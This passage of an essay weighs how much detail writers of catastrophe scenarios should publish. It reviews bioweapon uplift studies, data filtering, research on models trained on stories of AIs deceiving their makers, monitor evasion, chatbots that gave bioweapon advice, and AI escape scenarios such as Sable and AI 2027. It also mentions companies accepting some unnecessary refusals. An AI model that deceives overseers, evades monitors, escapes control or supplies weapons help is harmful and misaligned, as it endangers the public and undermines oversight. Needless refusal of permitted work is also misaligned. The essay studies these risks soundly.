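They left out 19 studies of newly emerging methods, which are closer to the case of a writer who reveals a new idea. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) summarises earlier research suggesting that reports of a new method lead to more deaths by that method, while reports of a familiar one seem to do so only when a celebrity used it. We would expect this if the information itself does some of the harm, since readers already know about the familiar methods.

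Many countries have guidelines that ask journalists not to describe the method used in a suicide. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of such guidelines from 11 countries. The share of reports that followed this advice rose by about a third after the guidelines were released. Only three studies measured suicide deaths. Their combined estimate was a 3 per cent decrease, with a confidence interval from a 16 per cent decrease to an 11 per cent increase.

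Journalists can learn to follow a rule very like the one on detail, but nobody has yet shown that following it saves lives. How an organisation introduces the rule may matter as much as its wording. The largest fall in deaths followed Austria's guidelines, and it was clearest in regions where the media worked closely with the people who wrote them.

These numbers do not transfer to mass-casualty attacks. About 4 per cent of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any widely read story reaches many people already at risk, but very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. A suicidal person can also act alone and quickly, whereas someone planning a large attack usually needs materials, skill and time. A published detail might therefore lead a suicidal reader to act within a month but leave a would-be attacker still years from success.

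Even if the effect were just as large, attempts would be too rare for anyone to detect it. At one attempt every 50 years, the invented starting rate in the expected-harm model, a 13 per cent rise would add one attempt about every 385 years. A scenario writer can reasonably take only the direction of the risk from suicide research. Coverage of a method can influence people who are already thinking of acting, and a famous or sympathetic figure probably makes the influence stronger.

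### Measuring how much help people get

Nobody can count attacks, so researchers use uplift studies to measure what people can do with an AI model's help. These studies test models rather than newspaper articles, but a model can give more help than an article because it supplies detailed text on request and answers questions about it for hours. If beginners cannot do something with that much help, a few paragraphs in a magazine are unlikely to be enough, unless they include something the model could not supply.

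Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set out what a good study needs. One group works with ordinary tools such as a search engine, another works with the AI model, and the model also does the tasks alone. Researchers then calculate a ratio:

> uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it as without it. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answers.

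The uplift ratio needs to be read alongside the underlying probabilities, because a rise in someone's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million gives the same ratio as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

Early studies found that AI models gave people little extra help. In 2024 RAND published an exercise in which 15 teams planned imaginary biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports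 that OpenAI tested 100 people in the same period and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance.

The RAND exercise used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who claim a model is safe to show that its effect falls within limits set in advance, which is much harder than failing to find a significant difference.

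### A much larger planning study

Gupta and colleagues ran a planning study for Amazon with 527 people who had at most a limited education in the relevant science. Each wrote a plan for an imaginary attack with one of four broad categories of weapon. One group used only a search engine, another used an unreleased Amazon model, and a third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

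The researchers defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement in score of at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. One category of weapon met this threshold. Amazon then added safeguards for that category and retested the model, which no longer crossed the threshold.

Depending on the category, however, the experts judged 19 to 69 per cent of the model's instruction to be as good as an expert teacher's. Good instruction evidently does not guarantee uplift, because some of it may be available through a search engine and some may be useless to a beginner. An editor who judges paragraphs by how expert they sound could therefore cut a harmless one and keep a harmful one.

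The three categories that missed the standard are not necessarily safe. Gupta and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each result when researchers test many at once. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is the wrong priority for safety research, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and they warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. Their argument is persuasive when the decision is whether to release a model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the experts' scores are estimates of what might have happened.

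### Beginners at a computer

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from tasks that people can finish on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, tested two groups of beginners. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did longer tasks under only one of these conditions. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

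Across eight sets of tasks, beginners' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. Beginners with AI still got most answers wrong, but experts also did badly on these hard questions. The assisted beginners beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

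The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help. In many cases, the beginners' skill in using the models limited the results, so people who learn to use them better could get more out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of those with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping.

On one set of tasks the AI group had no advantage, scoring 53 per cent against 58 per cent for the internet group. Everyone in both groups had received the key published paper, so the researchers suspect that participants had to read the right source but not search for it. They also report leaving out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only suggestive. If their explanation is right, much of the models' help on the other tasks was in finding the right document. A writer can give the same help with a single reference, which supports Esvelt's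 decision to leave references out of a sensitive paragraph.

The researchers recognised that their paper could be an attention hazard, since beginners could learn from it that this kind of help exists. They published it so that governments and biosecurity specialists could respond, and they reported only overall results, without operational detail.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help also works with physical equipment. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks' access to a fully equipped laboratory and set them five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the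 internet.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is too small to be meaningful, and the trial was a weak test because so few people succeeded. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

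Other measures gave some sign of a modest benefit. In an analysis done after the experiment, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. People who get further in eight weeks might well finish if they are given sixteen.

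Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. AI companies benefit when a study finds that their products do not help much with dangerous biology. But the funders had little room to influence the result, because they had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plan before they began and graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

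### Why good answers are not enough

Written tests and laboratory work reward different things. A test can score each answer separately, whereas a procedure works only if every step does. Suppose a procedure has six steps, and a beginner has a 70 per cent chance of managing each of the first five but only a 5 per cent chance of managing the last. The chance of completing it is about 0.8 per cent. If a model raises the first five chances to 95 per cent and cannot help with the last, the beginner completes the procedure about 4 per cent of the time. A written test on the first five steps would suggest that the beginner had almost mastered the subject. (All these numbers are invented.)

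Beginners also have trouble judging advice. Hong and colleagues point out that the test questions usually come from specialists, who write in technical language and can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A beginner may follow a bad suggestion for days. Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which may be why YouTube did so well.

Not everyone accepts that practical skill is such a barrier. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that studies like this trial understate the danger, because newer models can guide someone accurately through a demanding procedure. The trial gives that argument some support, since 55 per cent of the internet group managed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

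The laboratory result is reassuring for a writer who explains only the mechanism of a physical disaster. A reader who learns why a safeguard failed still lacks the instructions, and the people in the trial had access to far more instruction than any article contains. They were also given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The reassurance is weaker for more skilled readers. Chan and colleagues expect experts in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and organised groups to act on information more easily than individuals can. They also describe experiments in which a laboratory robot successfully followed instructions written by an AI model. As such equipment spreads, a lack of people with practical laboratory training will offer less protection against misuse.

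It is weakest for attacks on computers, which may never require anyone to touch laboratory equipment. People following a scenario about a payment network are probably most like the beginners at a computer, who did much better with AI. A model might supply some of the steps that a careful writer had left out. None of these studies tested that directly. Writers would learn more from a trial that gave people a mechanism-level article and an AI model, then measured how far they got, than from another test of the model alone.

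### Removing dangerous text from a model's education

Published details can also reach AI models, because developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from general knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the documents most relevant to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

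The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two technical terms from a list. This cut about 8 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9 per cent from a later stage. A less strict version sent the flagged documents from the later stage to a second program, which kept many of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

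The filtered models had far less knowledge of the dangerous subjects. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests, which prevented them from comparing the possible answers. They matched the ordinary model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in school and college biology. The filtered models still had less knowledge of the dangerous subjects than an unfiltered model after further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of material the filter had removed.

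This is encouraging for the rule on detail because it suggests that a reader can be well informed without the most dangerous material. But harmless knowledge may be harder to separate from dangerous knowledge when the subjects are closely related. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their check on harmless knowledge because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. They also measured whether a model could answer factual questions, but nobody tested whether a filtered model could still explain why a particular safeguard matters, which is closer to what a scenario writer has to do.

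Filtering also has a large gap, because the filtered models made good use of the answer when the researchers showed them a scientific abstract that contained it. A model that can search the web could therefore use a newly published detail the day it appears, whatever its developer had removed from the training data. The researchers note that a person could usually find the same page without the model, so the extra danger from the model may be small. But a writer who leaves a detail out protects against misuse in a way that a developer's filter cannot fully replace.

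The researchers also added false information about the dangerous subjects, hoping to confuse the models further. They found no convincing benefit, and the models' scores on those subjects often rose. A writer would probably do better to cut a dangerous passage than to disguise it with deliberate mistakes, which also mislead honest readers.

### When AI reads about AI disasters

A story that contains no dangerous instructions might still affect how an AI model trained on it behaves. If most of the AIs in a model's training text lie to their makers and seize power, the model may act the same way once it learns that it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment* (a misaligned system acts against the goals its developers intended). It resembles Bostrom's template hazard, with an AI model in place of the human reader who copies the villain.

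*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary text, and another from ordinary text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent extra in invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

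The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation and offering two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had based the questions on articles and textbooks about AI safety, but had invented documents to match only the questions from articles.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
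|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories about bad behaviour had a small effect. Misaligned choices rose by six percentage points on questions that matched the stories and did not rise on the others. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't show that the model had come to prefer bad behaviour.

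Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed general material about AI along with the disaster stories, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The stories about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it extended to questions the researchers had not written stories for.

Commercial models are trained further to be helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has already learned to recognise it. However, some ways of adding the stories late in training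 left the model worse after the safety training.

Because training is expensive, the researchers in this study trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. They tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting over several days with real tools. The models were too small for more realistic tests, and larger ones might respond more strongly or hardly at all.

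A single writer has little reason to worry about these results. The extra text about badly behaved AIs was about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly two million articles of 2,000 words each. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because other people quote it and argue about it, but it would still be a tiny part of a model's training data.

If the effect matters, developers can address it better than writers can, because they choose the training text. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers add examples of good behaviour, which lowered average scores on general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points in their experiments. Removing nearly all discussion of AI helped less than adding these examples, and asking writers to stop describing dangerous AI would also deprive readers of the warnings.

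Writers who want to help could still include an AI that faces the same temptation and makes the better choice. In many of the invented documents about good behaviour, the AI considered the harmful action before rejecting it. Suicide researchers have a similar idea called the *Papageno effect*, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide. They have found that stories about people who come through a crisis can reduce suicidal thinking. Even a scenario that ends badly could show, in a separate scene, what the system would have done if its developers had trained it properly.

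Details about how people monitor a model's reasoning deserve more caution. Tice and colleagues warn that discussing them at length could help a model work out when someone is watching it. A scenario can explain that an AI deceived its developers because they relied on a single monitor, and that they needed a second, independent check. An exact account of what the monitor looks for and how to avoid it would fail the use test, because it would help a person or a machine with concealment.

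## How published AI warnings handle detail, and what vagueness costs

Writers of AI warnings leave out a lot of detail, and only some explain why. Five widely read texts show how their practice varies.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, addresses a general audience and illustrates each kind of risk with a short story. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, devotes one of its three parts to Sable, an AI that escapes from an invented company. The other texts are the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the Associated Press explainer that ABC News carried, and Scribner's explainer for Axios.

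| Text | What it explains | What it leaves out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' story about bioterrorism | How a leaked AI model could make up for extremists' lack of skill | The disease and the method | To avoid inspiring an attack |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable | One way an escaped AI could defeat humanity | Most of the other ways | Any exact path is probably wrong |
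| Bengio and colleagues on biological and chemical risks | What kinds of help AI can give, and how uncertain the risk is | Instructions, and results that evaluators withheld | Laws, treaties and information hazards limit what researchers can publish |
| ABC News | Several scenarios, and whether people or AI would be in charge | How anyone would carry them out | None |
| Scribner | Two broad paths, and what AI still cannot do | How anyone would carry them out | None |

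Only Hendrycks and colleagues say they made their own scenario vague for safety, telling readers that it is "somewhat vague to reduce the risk of inspiring malicious actions". A sentence like that is easy to add, and readers then know that the missing detail is deliberate.

In the story, a company lets approved researchers use a powerful biology model, somebody leaks it, and extremists who had failed for years succeed. Even without the missing details, legislators can see that the leak was the turning point. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making developers prove that a model is safe before they release it openly, and holding them liable for harm. They add that developers should not use these requirements as an excuse to hide harmless information, such as a model's training data.

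The overview is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes AI systems that are several generations old. The factual pages before the story are also less careful than the story. They include an estimate of how many people already have the relevant skills, a mention of a gap in existing checks and a claim that attackers have the advantage, all of which could create an attention hazard. A writer who keeps the fiction vague should take at least as much care with the facts around it.

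### Why a detailed story can be less convincing

Yudkowsky and Soares had a different worry about detail. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they write that any guess about the exact path to disaster is likely to be wrong, and that critics could easily find implausible details in any story they told. They therefore tried to show that Sable had many options and that the plot followed an arbitrary one.

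They had reason to worry. Suppose a story contains six details, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is right is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5 per cent. A disaster of some kind could still be much more likely than that, so a critic who refutes one detail refutes the story but does little to weaken the general warning.

The details of Sable's story seem replaceable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a 40-minute video version, lists plot points that the makers simplified or removed to save time, and others that they changed to make Sable more like existing AI systems.

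But if the details do not matter, the general argument has to persuade readers alone, and several reviewers thought it failed. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, objects to "vague theoretical arguments" and to premises that Yudkowsky and Soares never set out clearly. Another critic, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expected the book to explain how an AI could kill everyone and concluded that it had not. The story of Sable includes a global pandemic, so the reviewer presumably wanted an argument that such a thing could happen, which one imagined example does not provide. A review in Lawfare likewise leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed.

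A favourable *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong defends Yudkowsky and Soares's lack of precision, pointing out how hard it is to predict who will do what and in what order. That seems right, but it only excuses them from predicting the sequence of events. They also claim that every sequence leads to the same outcome, and readers need reasons to believe that.

Scribner's explainer gives more useful detail. It lists abilities that AI would have to improve before it could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Readers can track AI's progress on each, and the list would not help anyone who wanted to do harm.

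The Associated Press explainer names the virus in a request that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic had already described the case, so the name probably did no damage, but it fails the need test because readers could understand the threat without it. Bengio and colleagues similarly mention some ways researchers got past the safeguards on AI models, although policymakers could learn that safeguards fail without being told how.

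### Transcripts that a newspaper could not print

On 29 April 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological weapons. Scientists had shared the transcripts with the newspaper because the chatbots' answers worried them. The report, which appeared in Malaysia's The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, shows how journalists can use evidence that is too dangerous to publish in full.

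One of the scientists was David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and he said it had described an attack in detail and answered questions he had not thought to ask. Relman asked the paper to withhold the name of the pathogen and other specifics, for fear of inspiring somebody. He also would not name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

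The paper disclosed both omissions and gave the reason for each. Leaving out the pathogen protects the public, but leaving out the chatbot's name mainly protects the company. Relman said that the company had added some safeguards after his tests but that they were inadequate. Readers cannot ask the company to respond because they don't know which one it was.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt shared conversations with chatbots made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but withheld others he thought too dangerous to share even with journalists. He and other scientists feared that news articles could give attackers a "road map", but they also hoped that public scrutiny would push the companies to make their products safer.

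Naming the companies at least got them to respond. All three said the chats contained too little detail to enable anyone to cause harm. An OpenAI spokesperson said one chat did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act. Google said its experts had found the information in Esvelt's chats to be public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Companies block some harmless answers as a precaution, and Sanderford said Anthropic accepted some unnecessary refusals for this reason.

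The published report mostly describes mechanisms and contains no recipe or working procedure. Its main findings are that chatbots can give advice nobody requested and can help with planning as well as science. A company could test for both problems, and a regulator could ask whether it had.

In a few places the report went further and included some of the chatbots' ideas about targets and delivery, along with more than readers needed about how safeguards had failed. These are operational subjects under the use test, though a phrase or two gives little uplift, because anyone acting on one of the ideas would still have nearly all the work to do. They fail the need test more clearly, because readers would have learned almost as much from a sentence saying that a chatbot had suggested a way to spread a disease.

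If the companies are right about the transcripts, the published fragments were harmless, but the story was also less alarming than it sounded. Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack. If he is right, the paper should have been more careful with the fragments, because a skilled reader may need only the idea.

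Readers cannot settle this disagreement because they have not seen the transcripts. The paper instead showed them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, a small example of tiered disclosure. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to Swiss watches and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together, but he worried about experienced people using AI.

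The seven experts make the report much more credible than the scientists' word alone would, but the newspaper chose them and did not say how many thought the chats were dangerous. It could have published that number without revealing anything to an attacker. An outside check was particularly valuable because the newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed to readers.

In 2023 Esvelt helped prepare a physical demonstration of what a chatbot could explain, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting on biological risks. A private demonstration can convince an audience without anyone publishing the details, and it works when a few officials can fix the problem. It puts less pressure on officials or companies that already know about a problem and have not acted, and the public still has to trust the people who saw it.

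### A warning seen more than 100 million times

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread included almost no detail that could have helped an attacker, but critics complained that it lacked other details too. Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". PBS reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

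In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) called Coxon's post vague and said it offered no proof and no examples that the public or regulators could act on. Coxon did not identify a project to stop, publish emails in which managers ignored a warning, or propose a law. A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, asked what people should do about the coming apocalypse, but the post did not say. Coxon mainly called on other AI researchers to speak up.

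Other journalists agreed. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that fear without evidence would lead to bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company and was not really a whistleblower.

The rule on detail did not require any of these omissions. Neither an email about an ignored warning nor a draft law would help anyone make a weapon. If Coxon had evidence that a particular manager had behaved recklessly, he could have published it as a record of past events, without predicting who would cause a catastrophe. He may have had other reasons to hold back, such as a duty of confidentiality like Relman's. Such an email also may not exist, because his complaint was about where the whole industry is heading.

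If that was his complaint, the best evidence for it would be that the companies lack a plan, and one of his former colleagues provided that evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that Coxon was correct and that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to get one. Because this statement is specific and names a company, outsiders can ask Anthropic about it every year. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also confirmed some of what Coxon had said.

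Hubinger's support showed that experts inside the company sincerely hold these beliefs, which had been one of Coxon's main claims, but sincere experts can be wrong. Coxon also gave up money: according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained anything from making the company's technology sound powerful. His sacrifice counters the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, but it is not evidence of how likely the disaster is.

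Coxon's remark that specific scenarios are hard to convey is fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares had the same difficulty even in a whole book. But the difficulty is easy to overstate, because Scribner described two broad paths in a short article the day after the thread appeared. Coxon could have done something similar and said, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, that he was deliberately leaving out the rest.

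The warning spread despite its vagueness. Another article in Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing, and concluded that the size of the audience was newer than the argument. Lambert thought that fear spreads because it is the simplest story, and details might have complicated this one. Several AI executives endorsed slowing development in the same month, so the vagueness did not prevent a political response either. Nobody has shown that the thread caused their endorsements, and Forlini may be right that a more specific thread would have achieved more.

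Forlini also saw an advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers who are uneasy about their work may find it easier to speak if nobody expects proof. This is a good argument for the first few people who speak out, but it weakens as their number grows. If every departing expert warns only that the world is in danger, the next letter gives readers little new information. Landymore had already written on the website Futurism in February 2026 that the letter of another departing Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, was "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma had led the company's research on safeguards and worked on defences against bioterrorism, so he probably knew a good deal that the public could safely have heard.

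### Asking outsiders to defer

People who work on these dangers professionally have made similar complaints. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* is an essay about biosecurity specialists in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Its author, a researcher in the field, accepted that dangerous information is a real problem but thought secrecy was damaging people's judgement. Junior researchers deferred to their seniors' priorities because they could not see the reasoning behind them. Many kept to a short list of approved projects, which one researcher called a "gospel". The main funder's staff could have explained their reasoning in private but had too little time.

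Secrecy also made it harder to persuade people outside the movement. A mentor of the author's said that advocates could not fully explain why they wanted particular policies, which had made others suspicious and was already causing a backlash. A sympathetic professor could not understand how anyone expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was.

The essay uses powered respirators, which protect the wearer from airborne disease, to illustrate the problem. Buying them for 1 per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so replacing them would average $8 billion a year, not counting storage. Any finance minister would ask what kind of disease could justify this and why cheaper masks would not do. Answering honestly might require describing threats that specialists prefer not to discuss.

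One commenter on the essay, who ran a grant programme in the field, said that much of the secrecy had nothing to do with dangerous information. Organisations also kept quiet because writing things up takes time or because they worried about donors and publicity, the commenter said, and they could start by being more open about harmless subjects. Others liked the author's idea of a private online forum for vetted people, which would help junior researchers but not the finance minister.

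The most practical suggestion was to justify a policy with the least hazardous argument that supports it. Natural pandemics justify many precautions, and laboratory accidents justify many more, so advocates seldom need to discuss deliberate attacks. When the author asked about the respirators, the commenter said accidents could justify developing better equipment and natural disease could justify stockpiling basic masks.

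Giving a safer reason in place of the secret one seems sound if the safer reason is enough to justify the policy. It is less honest if the advocate would not support the policy without the secret reason, and it could backfire if the listener finds out. It also doesn't explain the size of the precaution. The risk of a natural pandemic may justify stockpiling masks but not spending $40 billion on respirators, and the commenter's answer did not directly defend a purchase that large.

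Another commenter thought that any scenario detailed enough to convince a determined sceptic would probably be too dangerous to publish. If so, some sceptics will remain unconvinced, and specialists should accept that as a consequence of their own caution rather than blame the sceptics.

### What AI companies could safely publish

AI companies ask the public for the same kind of trust. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is that companies publish models of how each risk could lead to harm, "with potentially dangerous information redacted". A company can therefore get full marks on this criterion without publishing operational details.

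Meta and xAI scored highest on it, with 50 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia scored 25 per cent, five others scored 10 per cent, and Microsoft scored zero. Meta had published concrete scenarios for the outcomes it wanted to prevent, and xAI had divided one misuse scenario into five steps.

Companies can answer that they have good reasons to keep risk models private, and that SaferAI judged only what was in the frameworks, so a company with excellent unpublished models would still score badly. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge this, and that scoring involves judgement. The criterion accounts for only 4 per cent of a company's total score, so unpublished risk models are a small part of why the median total was 18 per cent. Companies can earn separate credit by having independent experts review their risk models, a reasonable alternative when the details are too sensitive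 to publish. Only Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored as much as 50 per cent for such reviews.

Much of the other vagueness that the researchers found is hard to justify on safety grounds. Most of the companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would be meaningful. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. An attacker would learn very little from such a standard, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise.

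Some companies describe outcomes precisely. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. Readers can ask why xAI's threshold is so much lower than OpenAI's, but they can't compare either with Google DeepMind's.

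Publishing a risk model does not make a company safe. xAI shared the top score for publishing its risk models, but its plans to reduce the risks scored 5 per cent, the lowest of all 12 companies. In its framework, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", without describing them. But because xAI had described the danger in some detail, its critics could point out how little it had promised to do about it.

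## Why scenario writers avoid predicting who will be responsible

Several of the best-known scenario writers invent the company at fault. Critics of xAI's safety plans can name the company because it published the plans itself, but someone writing about a future disaster has no such document to cite.

The most prominent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small Californian non-profit, published that April. It tells in detail how AI overtakes people at every kind of task within about three years. In one ending the leading company races ahead and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and people stay in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and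 the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style.

The group's stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so the scenario is a forecast as well as a story. But Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the American company at its centre, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and they imagine its competitors three to nine months behind. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, calls OpenBrain a composite of the leading American AI laboratories.

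AI 2027 invents both the American AI company OpenBrain and China's leading AI company, DeepCent. But it keeps China's real name, its ruling party and its leader's title, and it puts DeepCent's new data centre at a real nuclear power station. In the story, Chinese spies steal American AI secrets. The forecast therefore attributes a specific wrong to a real country, while it attributes OpenBrain's actions to no real American company.

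There is a practical reason to invent a name for the leading American company but use the rival country's real name. Several American companies could plausibly have been in the lead by 2027, but only China fits the part of America's main rival in AI, so readers would have recognized it under an invented name. That is a good reason to name China as a competitor but a weaker one to name it as a thief, because an unidentified foreign intelligence service could have stolen the secrets with much the same effect on the plot.

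### Other invented culprits

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable escapes from a fictional company called Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, also on the site, they gave the company sensible precautions so that readers would not think Sable escaped only because the writers were cynical about AI companies. They could not have chosen a real company's precautions so freely, because readers would have compared them with what that company actually does.

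*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios set in an invented industry, each with two endings. The scenarios are meant to help policymakers prepare for a range of futures "rather than predicting a single outcome". The leading American company, FrontierAI, appears both in a scenario where progress stalls and in one where AI improves itself beyond anyone's control. In the scenario where progress stalls, the company's biggest training run disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other. Readers who see the same company in such different outcomes are unlikely to mistake any of them for a prediction.

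The writers use real countries and blocs, including the United States, China and the European Union, but leave out a country's name where it does not matter. In the web version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, an unnamed EU "Member State surges ahead" in AI.

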